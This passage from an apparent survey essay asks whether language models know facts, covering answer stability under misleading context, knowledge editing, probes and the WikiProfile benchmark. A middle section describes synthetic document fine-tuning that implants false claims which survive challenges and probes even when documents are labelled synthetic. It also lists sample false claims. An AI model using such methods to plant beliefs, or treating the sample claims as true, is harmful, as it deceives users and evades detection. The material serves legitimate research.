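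Their most striking result comes from a pilot with Qwen3-30B, which had answered 995 questions correctly in every try but got only 33.8 percent of them right with misleading context added. For instance, it had correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when its peers agreed on Palis. Accuracy fell much less in the main tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after a single piece of misleading context, for facts in the bottom and top 35 percent by neighbour score (which is higher when the model answers questions about related facts correctly).

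| Model | Other agents, low score | Other agents, high score | Sources, low score | Sources, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8 | 82.4 | 75.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 77.3 | 88.1 | 77.8 | 87.1 |
| OLMo2-32B | 71.4 | 81.3 | 80.3 | 88.2 |

A model that also knows the surrounding facts is harder to mislead, by 8 to 12 points. But even for the best-supported facts, all of which had passed the thirty-fold test, 12 to 19 percent of the answers were wrong. The table's percentages leave out refusals, so they don't reflect that the thinking version of Qwen3 declined more often on low-scoring facts, which is a better response to pressure than naming the wrong person.

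The number of agents that disagreed also mattered. When all of them gave the wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 97 to 62 percent on low-scoring facts and from 98 to 81 percent on high-scoring ones. Accuracy was much higher when a single agent gave the right answer. Xu and colleagues compare this to Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which one dissenter made people much less likely to go along with a mistaken majority. A simpler explanation is also possible, because the dissenting agent puts the right answer into the prompt, where the model can read it.

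### A user's objection

A user's objection differs from a disagreement among agents because it comes after the model has already answered, and from the person the model is supposed to help. If the people who rate a chatbot's answers in training prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot might say "You're right, it was the Haçienda" out of something like politeness.

A user who asks only "Are you sure?" gives someone who knows the answer a reason to check it again, but no new reason to change it. Xu and colleagues similarly prompted models to reconsider the answers they had given after reading the misleading conversation. Qwen3's accuracy on low-scoring facts rose from 70.8 to 83.5 percent. Since the request contained no information about the right answer, the model must still have had many of these facts while it was getting them wrong. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer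 was less reliable, and lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy on the equivalent questions from 74.0 to 68.1 percent.

Reconsidering helped here partly because the models had just been misled and so had many wrong answers to correct. To test how a model handles objections in general, one should raise the same objection to its right answers and its wrong ones. If it changes both equally often, it is responding to the objection, and knowing the fact is not making it more likely to keep a right answer.

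### Multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions allow a change that nobody could mistake for evidence, which is to shuffle the options. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, used it to examine six methods that researchers use to decide whether a model knows an answer. One method looks at the probability the model gives its answer, another asks whether it needs more information, and another trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the questions that a method counts as known before and after a change to the prompt, their overlap is

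$$\frac{|A_1\cap A_2|}{|A_1\cup A_2|}.$$

Zhao and colleagues calculated the same overlap for the questions counted as unknown and combined the two overlaps with a harmonic mean. A score of 1 would mean that every verdict stayed the same. On questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, shuffling the options for Mistral-7B reduced the score to 0.40 for the method based on probabilities. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the score to 0.04 for the method that asks about more information.

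Shuffling also changed the models' answers. Among questions that a method counted as known both times, Mistral gave the same answer after shuffling only 53 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the method, so these methods don't detect a settled answer. OLMo-2-7B gave the same answer only 10 to 26 percent of the time. Choosing at random among four options would give about 25 percent, so OLMo may have been choosing largely by position, unless something went wrong in the scoring.

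The methods also disagreed with one another about the same model and prompt. In the worst case, two of them gave the same verdict on only 7 percent of questions. Much of this disagreement comes from the methods' different cut-offs. Some were as high as 0.98, which made the method reject almost everything, and others were as low as 0.01. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the extreme cut-offs with 0.5, one method's consistency under shuffling rose from 0.05 to 0.48, which is still so low that researchers would need to ask the question in several settings.

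Moving from a free answer to multiple choice is a bigger change than shuffling, because a model may recognise a name in the list that it couldn't produce. The opposite failure, such as naming the Boardwalk in a free answer but picking the Haçienda when both are listed, is harder to excuse, because the list should only have made the original answer easier to give.

### Roles and languages

Developers often tell a model to play a part. The instruction "You are a friendly Manchester tour guide" should change the tone of its answer about Oasis but not the club it names. But if a user asks the model to play a music journalist in 1980, it should answer as if it had never heard of the band. A wrong answer in character is weak evidence of ignorance, because the model may know a fact that its character doesn't. The tester can ask the model to drop the role and answer truthfully. If it still gives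 the character's answer, the role has changed more than how it speaks.

Asking a question in another language changes the words but not the proposition, so someone fluent in both languages should give the same answer. A tester first has to check that the model understands the question, for instance by having it translate the question into English, and has to count "Firenze" and "Florence" as the same answer. If a model translates a Turkish question correctly and answers it correctly in English, but gives a different answer in Turkish, poor comprehension can't be the reason.

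The philosopher Saul Kripke described a person in a similar position. Pierre grows up in France believing, in French, that "Londres" is pretty. Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours and concludes that "London" is not pretty, without realising that the two names refer to the same city. Kripke found it puzzling what Pierre believes about London. Pierre's excuse doesn't apply to the model if it can translate "Londres" as "London" whenever someone asks. As with rewording, declining to answer in Turkish is a weaker sign of ignorance than giving a conflicting answer.

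### Right once and right every time

Any single-try score hides failures of this kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark, measured how many such a score can hide. It contains 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, an original and three close variants. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four correctly across repeated tries.

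The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they could solve every family, but when every try had to succeed, they passed only 85.8 percent of families on average (range 80.5 to 92.4 percent). With four tries at each prompt, passing a family takes sixteen correct answers. A model with an independent 97 percent chance each time would pass only 61 percent of families, so the errors must cluster in particular families, and the best models seem dependable on the rest.

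Most of those weak spots lie outside factual knowledge. The exam covers counting, colours, arithmetic and following instructions as well as commonsense, and 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image. Kelly and colleagues also chose starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so 85.8 percent doesn't estimate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. It also doesn't measure the share of facts that a model knows. But closed-book benchmarks that ask each question once also can't show whether a model keeps its answer when the setting changes. A factual version of the exam could put each question in several settings and require the right answer in all of them.

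### When a knower may change the answer

It would be unfair to require the right answer even in settings that contain good reasons to change it, such as a contradiction from the band's biographer. A model that kept its answers whatever anyone said would also be impossible to correct when it was wrong. So stability can't be an unqualified condition of knowledge.

Nozick himself was stricter. In one of his examples, a dictator is killed and the newspapers report it, but later every newspaper and broadcaster falsely denies it. One man happens to miss the denials and goes on believing the truth. Nozick thinks the man doesn't know the dictator is dead, because he would have believed the denials if he had heard them, and it makes no difference that believing them would have been reasonable. By this standard, a model could stop knowing where Oasis first played because a false rumour had become common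 among its users, even in conversations that never mentioned the rumour. That seems too strict, at least for a test of what the model itself has retained.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, offers a better way to judge a changed answer. If $p$ is the fact and $e$ is whatever the prompt adds, then

$$\frac{\Pr(p\mid e)}{\Pr(\neg p\mid e)}=\frac{\Pr(p)}{\Pr(\neg p)}\times\frac{\Pr(e\mid p)}{\Pr(e\mid\neg p)}.$$

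Suppose a model is 99 percent sure that the answer is the Boardwalk, which is odds of 99 to 1. A friend then says "the Haçienda", and the friend would be five times as likely to say that if the Boardwalk were wrong as if it were right. The odds should fall to about 20 to 1, so a model that switches has overreacted or was never that sure. If the biographer says it instead, and would be 200 times as likely to say it if the Boardwalk were wrong, the odds fall to about 1 to 2 and switching is reasonable.

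This suggests that a changed answer counts against knowledge if the added material would not justify the change for someone who began nearly certain of the right answer. By this standard, repeating the question, shuffling the options or adding a harmless sentence never justifies a different answer, because the factor is 1, and a stranger's objection rarely justifies one.

Agreement among several agents is harder to judge because their answers may not be independent. If five independent witnesses each reduced the odds of a belief by a factor of five, together they would reduce them by a factor of 3,125, which is enough to overturn almost any belief. Five agents who had copied one another would reduce the odds by no more than a single witness would, a factor of five. Some of Qwen3's changes of answer when a group unanimously disagreed may therefore have been reasonable, depending on the information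 it had about the group.

By contrast, a true remark about the wrong answer, such as that Leibniz worked on the calculus, is no reason to doubt a fact about Newton. Xu and colleagues found that as such remarks accumulated, accuracy kept falling sharply on low-scoring facts but stayed fairly steady on high-scoring ones. Of all their results, the losses on low-scoring facts are the clearest evidence against knowledge. Still, a person in a pub quiz might take a string of remarks about Leibniz as a hint, so it would be cleaner to tell the model that the remarks come from an unrelated conversation.

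Nobody can say exactly how much a biographer's word should count, but a tester can check whether a model responds to the quality of a reason at all. The model should change its answer more readily for a biographer than for a stranger, and more readily when its answer is wrong. Xu and colleagues found roughly this pattern. More authoritative sources did more damage to models' answers than friends or social media did, and the damage was greater for low-scoring facts.

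A person who gives way to the biographer may no longer know where Oasis first played. A model's weights don't change during the conversation, so the next user who asks will probably get "the Boardwalk" again. If the model changed its answer for a good reason, we can fairly say that it knows the fact and was persuaded otherwise in one conversation. If it would have changed its answer for anyone, whether the next user gets the right answer depends on nobody mentioning another club in that conversation.

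## Facts implanted by training and which relations come with them

Training can change a model's answer permanently, while a persuasive prompt changes it only for the length of a conversation, so training allows a stronger test of what comes with a fact. Nobody can say exactly which sentences taught a model where Dante was born, or how often they gave the fact in reverse or drew conclusions from it. Researchers who implant a fact know all of this because they chose the text and when to train on it. If the model's answer for the temperature to bake a cake is 350°F before the training and 450°F afterwards, they can check what else changed. The studies of reversal and two-hop questions that used invented people had the same advantage.

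Most implanted claims are false, which helps ensure that the model did not already hold them. The experiments therefore test belief, which is only part of knowledge.

### Three ways to implant a claim

The simplest way to implant a claim is to state it in the prompt. *Believe It or Not* had a Claude model write 20 system prompts (instructions that a model reads before the user's question) for each claim, all as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best.

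Knowledge editing changes a small part of the weights. ROME, a method from 2022, treats part of one middle layer as a lookup table in the form of a matrix $W$. When the model has read "France", it forms a vector $k$, the key, and the product $Wk$ carries information about France to later layers, which may turn it into "Paris". To make the model say "Rome" instead, the editor finds a vector $v^*$ that produces "Rome" and changes the matrix so that $k$ leads to $v^*$. The smallest change that does this is

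$$\Delta=\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad (W+\Delta)k=v^*.$$

ROME uses a weighted version of this formula. For any other key $k'$, the edit changes the output by $v^*-Wk$ times $k^{\top}k'/k^{\top}k$. It therefore also changes facts with similar keys, even those that should stay the same, and does not change facts with unrelated keys, even when they should be updated. A later method, AlphaEdit, also requires $\Delta K_0=0$, where $K_0$ is a collection of keys for facts that the edit should not change.

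Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is much closer to how models learn ordinary facts. In the version used for *Believe It or Not*, it has three steps:

1. Describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true.
2. Have a language model invent kinds of documents from that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then write and revise thousands of them.
3. Fine-tune the target model to predict the text of 40,000 such documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that it does not bring up the claim everywhere.

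The documents average about 500 tokens, and writing a full set cost roughly $80 per claim.

### What follows from an edited fact

Early tests of editing checked whether the model gave the new answer, including when the question was reworded, and whether unrelated facts survived. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, also tested whether the model updated related facts that the edit should change and kept those it should not. If an edit gives the singer Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe, the model should now list Prince among Carminowe's siblings, and should name Carminowe when someone asks about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains about 4,000 edits with questions like these. They counted an edit only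 if the model gave the new answer when asked directly, and counted a question only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit.

The editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 percent accuracy. The edits carried over well to other names for the same subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson for Prince, but much less well to logical consequences, such as the reversed sibling question. The model GPT-J, edited with ROME, got 53.8 percent of these consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5 percent for popular ones, which have more facts that depend on one another.

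The models did better when Cohen and colleagues left the weights alone and put the claim in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On the random subjects, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model averaged 82.5 percent with the prompt, compared with 48.7 percent after editing with ROME. This model could work out many of the claim's consequences, so a lack of reasoning skill can't explain most of its failures after editing.

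In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) found a sharper contrast with questions that require chaining two to four facts. In one example, they edited a model so that James Watt created the film character WALL-E and the University of Glasgow had its headquarters in Beijing. They then asked for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator is based. They used only chains in which GPT-J could recall every unedited fact, and counted a question as correct if the model answered any of three wordings correctly. The results for ROME and MEMIT, a related method that spreads the change over several layers, follow.

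| GPT-J | Recalls every single fact in the chain | Multi-hop question right | Right with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| After ROME | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| After MEMIT | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that these methods "hard code" facts into the model instead of integrating them. The fall from 40.5 percent probably overstates the damage, because the unedited model may have answered some questions by association. WALL-E, Pixar and Pixar's home town of Emeryville occur together in ordinary text, whereas no text connects WALL-E with Beijing. The low scores with written reasoning are harder to dismiss. A model that has the edited facts available should be able to write them down one at a time, so these models may have failed to retrieve the new answer when they phrased the intermediate step in their own words.

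Later methods have not solved the problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five methods on GPT-J with RippleEdits. On average, 63 percent of the related facts that should have changed did, but 65 percent of those that should have stayed the same went wrong. AlphaEdit did slightly better than average on the facts that should change (67 percent) but worse on the others (71 percent went wrong). The damage was greater when the keys of the facts to be preserved were closer to the key of the edited fact, as we would expect from the formula for $\Delta$. Their new method, which plans the changes to a group of related facts together, improved both kinds of score by at least 7 percent.

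Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, reports much lower scores on 100 edits from the same benchmark:

| | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| ROME | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 14.1% | 16.8% |
| New fact supplied in the prompt | 39.6% | 43.8% |

Singh gives one overall score, while Huang and colleagues separate the facts that should change from those that should not, so the figures are not comparable. But on Qwen, ROME did no better than leaving the model unedited, and supplying the fact in the prompt still did much better, as it had three years earlier.

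Singh also found a flaw in three other sets of editing questions, one of them from MQuAKE. All 1,689 questions he examined ask for the answer after the edit, and none requires the model to ignore the edit. A model would therefore lose no points for repeating the new claim whenever its subject came up. A fair test of an implanted fact needs questions whose answers the edit should not change, such as the one about Prince's mother.

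### How deeply a model believes an implanted claim

The editing benchmarks mostly use short questions with short answers. *Believe It or Not* covers a wider range of behaviour. The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, using prompts, AlphaEdit and SDF. Another language model then judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses.

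The researchers tested generality with tasks that depend on a claim without mentioning it. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, recommend safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models given the claim in a prompt and models trained on documents both used it in most of these tasks, unless the claim was wildly implausible. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to use it. AlphaEdit may have been at a disadvantage because it accepts only single-sentence changes, so the researchers had to break each detailed story into many of them. However, making more edits per story didn't help.

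Prompting and SDF produced different results when the researchers challenged the claim. They told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. In other tests, they asked it to find the error in a text that stated the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. One claim was that Kansas voters passed an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, though they actually rejected it. The prompted model gave the false result at first but reported the true one when told to answer from common sense. The model trained on documents kept giving the false result, including the invented margin of 52 to 48 percent, and defended it in debate. More reasoning also made little difference. A Qwen model with implanted claims changed sides while reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases.

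One challenge did work. When the model found a detailed account of the truth through what looked like a web search, its belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. But when the original Llama received a search result supporting the false claim, it abandoned the truth about as often. The implanted claims were roughly as easy to dislodge as facts the model had learned in the normal way. This is the comparison that matters, because holding implanted claims to a higher standard than ordinary facts would reveal little about whether the model believed them.

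The trained models may also have been only pretending to believe the claims. To check this, the researchers told a model without this training to pretend that each claim was true. It did this well on direct questions, but it often dropped the pretence when told to scrutinise its answers or when a wrong answer would have harmed someone. The models trained on documents mostly kept to their claims even in the harmful cases, at least for the more plausible claims. On a view like Stalnaker's, which ties belief to action, this is better evidence of belief than answers to direct questions.

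For the last measure, the researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activity to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claims. For most claims, both prompting and SDF led the probe to classify the false statement as true and the true one as false. Since the prompted models gave up their claims so easily, passing this probe can't guarantee a settled belief.

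A stricter probe had the specific job of finding implanted falsehoods. The researchers put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller Llama model and looked for any single direction in its activity that separated false from true, including on a subject left out of the probe's training. The results for SDF varied with the plausibility of the claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | Did it usually survive challenges? | Did the strict probe detect it? |
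|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes | Yes |
| False version of a known event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes | No |

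The probe's ability to detect implanted claims doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them, because the probe may have picked up on the style of the synthetic documents, which use words of surprise more often than web pages do. The link between a claim's plausibility and how well it takes hold is better supported, because it also appears in behaviour. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained about 60 percent of the variation.

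### Two laws of gravity

The hardest case to interpret is the altered law of gravity. Under the real law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to a quarter, and under the implanted law it cuts the force to an eighth:

$$F\propto\frac{1}{r^2}\qquad\text{became}\qquad F\propto\frac{1}{r^3}.$$

After training, the model used the cubic law of gravity to solve physics problems. Its beliefs about gravity also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when shown a text that stated the cubic law and asked what was wrong with the text, the model could identify the law as false.

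That request included a strong hint, namely that the text came from a model with false beliefs. But the same request usually failed to expose the more plausible claims, so the model must also have kept enough of the real physics to recognise the error. It had also done more than memorise some sentences about cubes, because the new law appeared in an estimate about planets.

The model seems to have had both laws, and the type of task determined which one it used. Elga and Rayo's access table describes this well, with the cubic law listed under solving problems and the square law under finding mistakes. People can be in a similar state for a while. Someone whose office has moved may set off for the old building one morning, even though they would have corrected a colleague who gave the old address. But they will probably go to the right place the next day, whereas the model will calculate with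 cubes again in the next conversation, even after finding the error.

If knowing requires a settled answer, this model no longer knows the real law of gravity, even though it has retained that law. It does not clearly believe the cubic law either. Physics problems alone would not have revealed the first point, and asking only for criticism of the text would not have revealed the second.

### The same claim, learned in different ways

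What a model can do with an implanted claim depends on the training text as well as on the claim's plausibility. *Believe It or Not* also tested training sets of 40,000 documents that differed in how many different instructions were used to generate them. At one extreme, the documents were all paraphrases of the original description. Greater variety hardly affected belief on direct questions, so a benchmark of such questions would have missed its main effect, which was to make the models much better at using the claim in indirect tasks.

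In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pre-training of OLMo from intermediate versions and added passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They trained it on each passage once, ten times in identical form, or ten times in different wordings. After every training step, they measured the log probability the model assigned to the correct ending of three kinds of sentence: one copied from the passage, a paraphrase of it, and one that combined information from several sentences in the passage.

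All three rose as soon as the model met a passage and then declined as training moved on to other text. The rise was largest for the copied sentence and smallest for the one that combined information. When the passages came in different wordings, the gap between the copied sentence and its paraphrase almost disappeared. Identical repetition produced larger gains at first, but the model also forgot them faster. To measure this, Chang and colleagues calculated the share of the gain that remained,

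$$R=\frac{\ell_{\text{later}}-\ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}}-\ell_{\text{before}}},$$

where $\ell$ is the log probability of the right ending. If it climbed from −10 to −6 and later fell to −9, the model would have kept a quarter of what it gained. By the end, after 2,000 steps, the two kinds of repetition had led to similar results.

These are changes in probability, and a model could improve on all three measures without being able to answer a question. But they show that a model can acquire some of the relations without the others, even when it learns a fact in ordinary pre-training. A model tested soon after training on several identical statements of a fact would seem to know it better on those sentences than on paraphrases, because of the wording in its training data.

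*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a single small Qwen model trained on documents about some 1,000 false claims and a number of true ones, with each document's claim placed before it in a marked part of the prompt. The model was then given a new claim in that part of the prompt, and a response counted only if it acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt. On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the model came close to models trained separately on each claim, except for events after the end of its training data. But it gave up the claim more easily when a user asked whether it was sure and then cited authoritative sources against it.

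The researchers also tried rewarding the model for using the claim without saying where it came from. This raised some of its scores. But training a model to pass any behavioural test makes that test somewhat less informative, and the researchers warn that the model may simply have learned not to mention the prompt.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that whether a belief holds across contexts probably depends mostly on its content and less on how the model acquired it. The results on plausibility support this, since the same procedure worked well for the claim about Indonesia and badly for the one about gravity. But content can't explain why varied documents led to more indirect uses of a claim than paraphrases did, or why the Kansas claim survived a challenge after SDF but not after prompting.

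### From false beliefs to knowledge

Nobody can know that Kansas passed the amendment, because it didn't. But training rewards a model for predicting text whether or not it is true, so there is no reason to think that only falsehoods can be implanted with some of the relations and not others. A part of MQuAKE that uses real changes, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister, supports this. After editing with ROME, GPT-J recalled all of the new facts but answered only 11.3 percent of the multi-hop questions correctly with written reasoning, compared with 46.8 percent for the original facts before editing.

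The results on resistance are harder to apply to true facts. A false claim conflicts with what the model learned earlier, and a model that drops the cubic law when asked to look for errors is doing as a good physicist would. The same scrutiny should usually support a true fact, so the failures with egregious claims are weak evidence that models would abandon true facts. Claims about events after the training data ends are a better guide because nothing the model had read contradicted them, and those claims held up well after SDF.

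The successes of SDF raise a different problem, because the models learned what the documents repeated largely regardless of whether the source was credible. In one variation, the researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. The models still believed all but the egregious claims about as strongly as before. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones made no difference either. Only training the model to *pretend* in conversations that a claim was true reliably kept it from believing the claim.

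Whether a true belief formed this way is knowledge depends on how people chose the training text. If they checked that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk and would have written something else had it been false, the model's belief tracks the truth through them, much as a child's does through a careful teacher. If they made up a venue and happened to be right, the model's belief is true by luck. The models in these two cases could have identical weights, and would then give the same answers to every question about the band.

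## Storing a fact, retrieving it and knowing it

When a model fails to answer a question correctly, it may never have learned the relevant fact, or it may have stored the fact in its weights but be unable to retrieve it. These cases are harder to tell apart for ordinary facts than for invented or implanted ones, because researchers rarely know what text the model was trained on.

### Ten questions about each fact

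Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, to separate the two kinds of failure using only a model's answers. It contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers very probably use in training. A version of Google's Gemini picked out names, dates and other details that a reader could not guess from the preceding text. It then wrote questions about them and used web searches to discard any question with more than one right answer. People checked the 237 facts for which four strong models had all failed the same question, and discarded 43.

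Each fact comes with ten questions:

- Two recreate the setting in which the model probably met the fact. One gives the article's text up to the answer and asks the model to continue, and the other adds a direct question to the same text.
- Four are closed-book questions, two direct and two reverse. One of each pair stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other sounds more natural.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the closed-book questions.

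For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money names three of its founders and then stops at "along with bassist", and the model has to supply the name Bobby Paterson.

A model has encoded a fact $f$ if it passes at least one of the questions that include the article's text, with thinking switched off:

$$\exists q\in E_f,\quad g(q)>0.5.$$

Here $E_f$ is the set of those two questions. As before, $g(q)$ is the share of right answers, and knowing the fact means passing all four closed-book questions. In this scheme, recall means producing an encoded fact in answer to a question posed in a different setting. Every fact falls into one of five profiles, and the table gives the percentage of facts in each for four of the 13 models.

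| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

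The strongest models had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent without thinking, and 11 to 12 percent even with thinking. Larger Gemma 3 models had encoded far more facts but also had more that they could not recall. GPT-5.2 had encoded 92.1 percent, slightly less than GPT-5, although it is the newer model. Even so, it had encoded more than 70 percent of the facts it did not know.

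Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from their definitions, because encoding a fact requires passing only one question out of two, while knowing it requires passing four out of four. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of passing each question would encode 99 percent of the facts but know only 66 percent, even though every question was equally hard for it.

The direct questions alone are a fairer test, since they ask for the same answer as the article's text. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded. For the other 17 percent, it could supply the answer when given the article, but not reliably when asked directly. This is still a failure of recall, but the rate is about half the headline figure.

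Completing the article may not prove that the model had stored the fact, because a hundred words of context can help it guess. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) could check what a model had read, because the developers of OLMo 2 publish all its training text. Three sizes of OLMo 2 got 70 to 83 percent of multiple-choice questions right when the material was in that text, and 33 to 44 percent when the questions were about later events. The second range is lower than a fair sample would give, because Ye and colleagues had removed every question that any of the models could answer without options. A similar control for WikiProfile would count how often a model completed articles about events too recent for it to have read about.

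### Rare facts and reversed questions

The strongest models have encoded most of the rare facts in WikiProfile but often fail to recall them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited fifth of the pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones without thinking, compared with 84.6 percent of the popular ones. This is probably because a question about a popular fact is more likely to resemble something in the training text.

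Ye and colleagues found a similar gap in OLMo 2 for facts about rare subjects, meaning those whose names occur only once in the training text. A probe separated the models' internal activity on such facts with 84 percent success, but the models expressed the facts only 54 percent of the time. The two figures come from different tasks, so the 30-point difference does not measure how much information the models held but did not express.

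Rewording the questions made no difference on average in WikiProfile, but reversing them did. GPT-5 passed both reverse questions for 74 percent of the facts it had encoded, about nine points fewer than for direct questions. When the models could choose from four options, however, nine of the 13 did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one, but the result supports a weaker claim. When the options include the band Love and Money, the model can go from the band to its bassist, the order it learned, so a one-way link would be enough. It could also eliminate some of the options. Still, a model that picks the right band at least accepts the reversed statement, as it should if it knows the fact. If elimination does not explain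 most of these successes, they are good evidence that a model can know a fact and still fail to answer the reversed question.

### Looking for the answer inside the model

WikiProfile treats a fact as stored only if the model can produce it in some setting. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, instead looked for signs of the right answer among the words that a model ranked just below its wrong one. A model that named Seattle as the capital of Washington state, for instance, also gave Olympia a high probability. On a set of general questions, Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer first 17.2 percent of the time and in the top five 57.9 percent of the time.

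This scoring was generous because it accepted any word or part of a word that shared three consecutive letters with the right answer, so "Olympics" would have counted as "Olympia". The same study has better evidence from an experiment that stopped models from replying "unsure". Llama 3 70B then answered 23.0 percent of questions on the most popular subjects correctly, up from 11.2 percent. Its wrong answers presumably increased too, but many of its refusals had evidently concealed a right answer, as Albert's doubts did in the history quiz.

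Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition of knowledge that does not depend on which answer a model happens to give. A model knows the answer to a question to the degree that it ranks right answers above plausible wrong ones. If $A$ is the set of right answers, $W$ the set of wrong ones and $S$ a way of scoring them, then

$$K_q=\frac{|\{(a,w)\in A\times W : S(q,a)>S(q,w)\}|}{|A|\times|W|}.$$

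Knowledge is perfect when $K_q=1$. The scores can come from a model's outputs or its internal activity. The model has "hidden knowledge" if an internal score ranks the answers better than any output-based score.

They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company makes a certain product. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the right one if it was missing. They compared several ways of scoring the answers. The table shows three of these methods for Gemma 2 9B on the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

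| Answer | Right? | Probability of giving this answer | Probability of calling it correct when asked | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
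| $K_q$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranked the answers better than any output score did, for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average $K$ was about 40 percent higher than that of the best output score, with the difference ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. For 7.2 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries.

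Calling this perfect knowledge overstates the result. The probe estimates the probability that an answer is right, and it gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.465. With a cutoff of 0.5, it would have classified the best answer on the list as wrong. Ranking an answer first shows that the model has some information in favour of that answer, but not that the model believes it, just as someone can think one horse is more likely to win than any other without believing that it will win.

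### What a probe may add

It is also unclear how much of the 40 percent comes from information in the model. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, whereas the output scores had no such training. The probe could have learned from these examples that right answers to questions about manufacturers tend to look a certain way, or that models tend to make certain mistakes. Its scores would then reflect the researchers' labels as well as the model's information.

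The probe could hardly have learned the individual facts in this way, because it was a simple linear classifier and the researchers kept the test questions out of its training data. Learning who wrote 500 books, for example, would not have taught it who wrote another. But a general rule about which answers look right could still improve the ranking. To rule this out, researchers would need to train a probe on the text of the answers instead of the model's internal activity.

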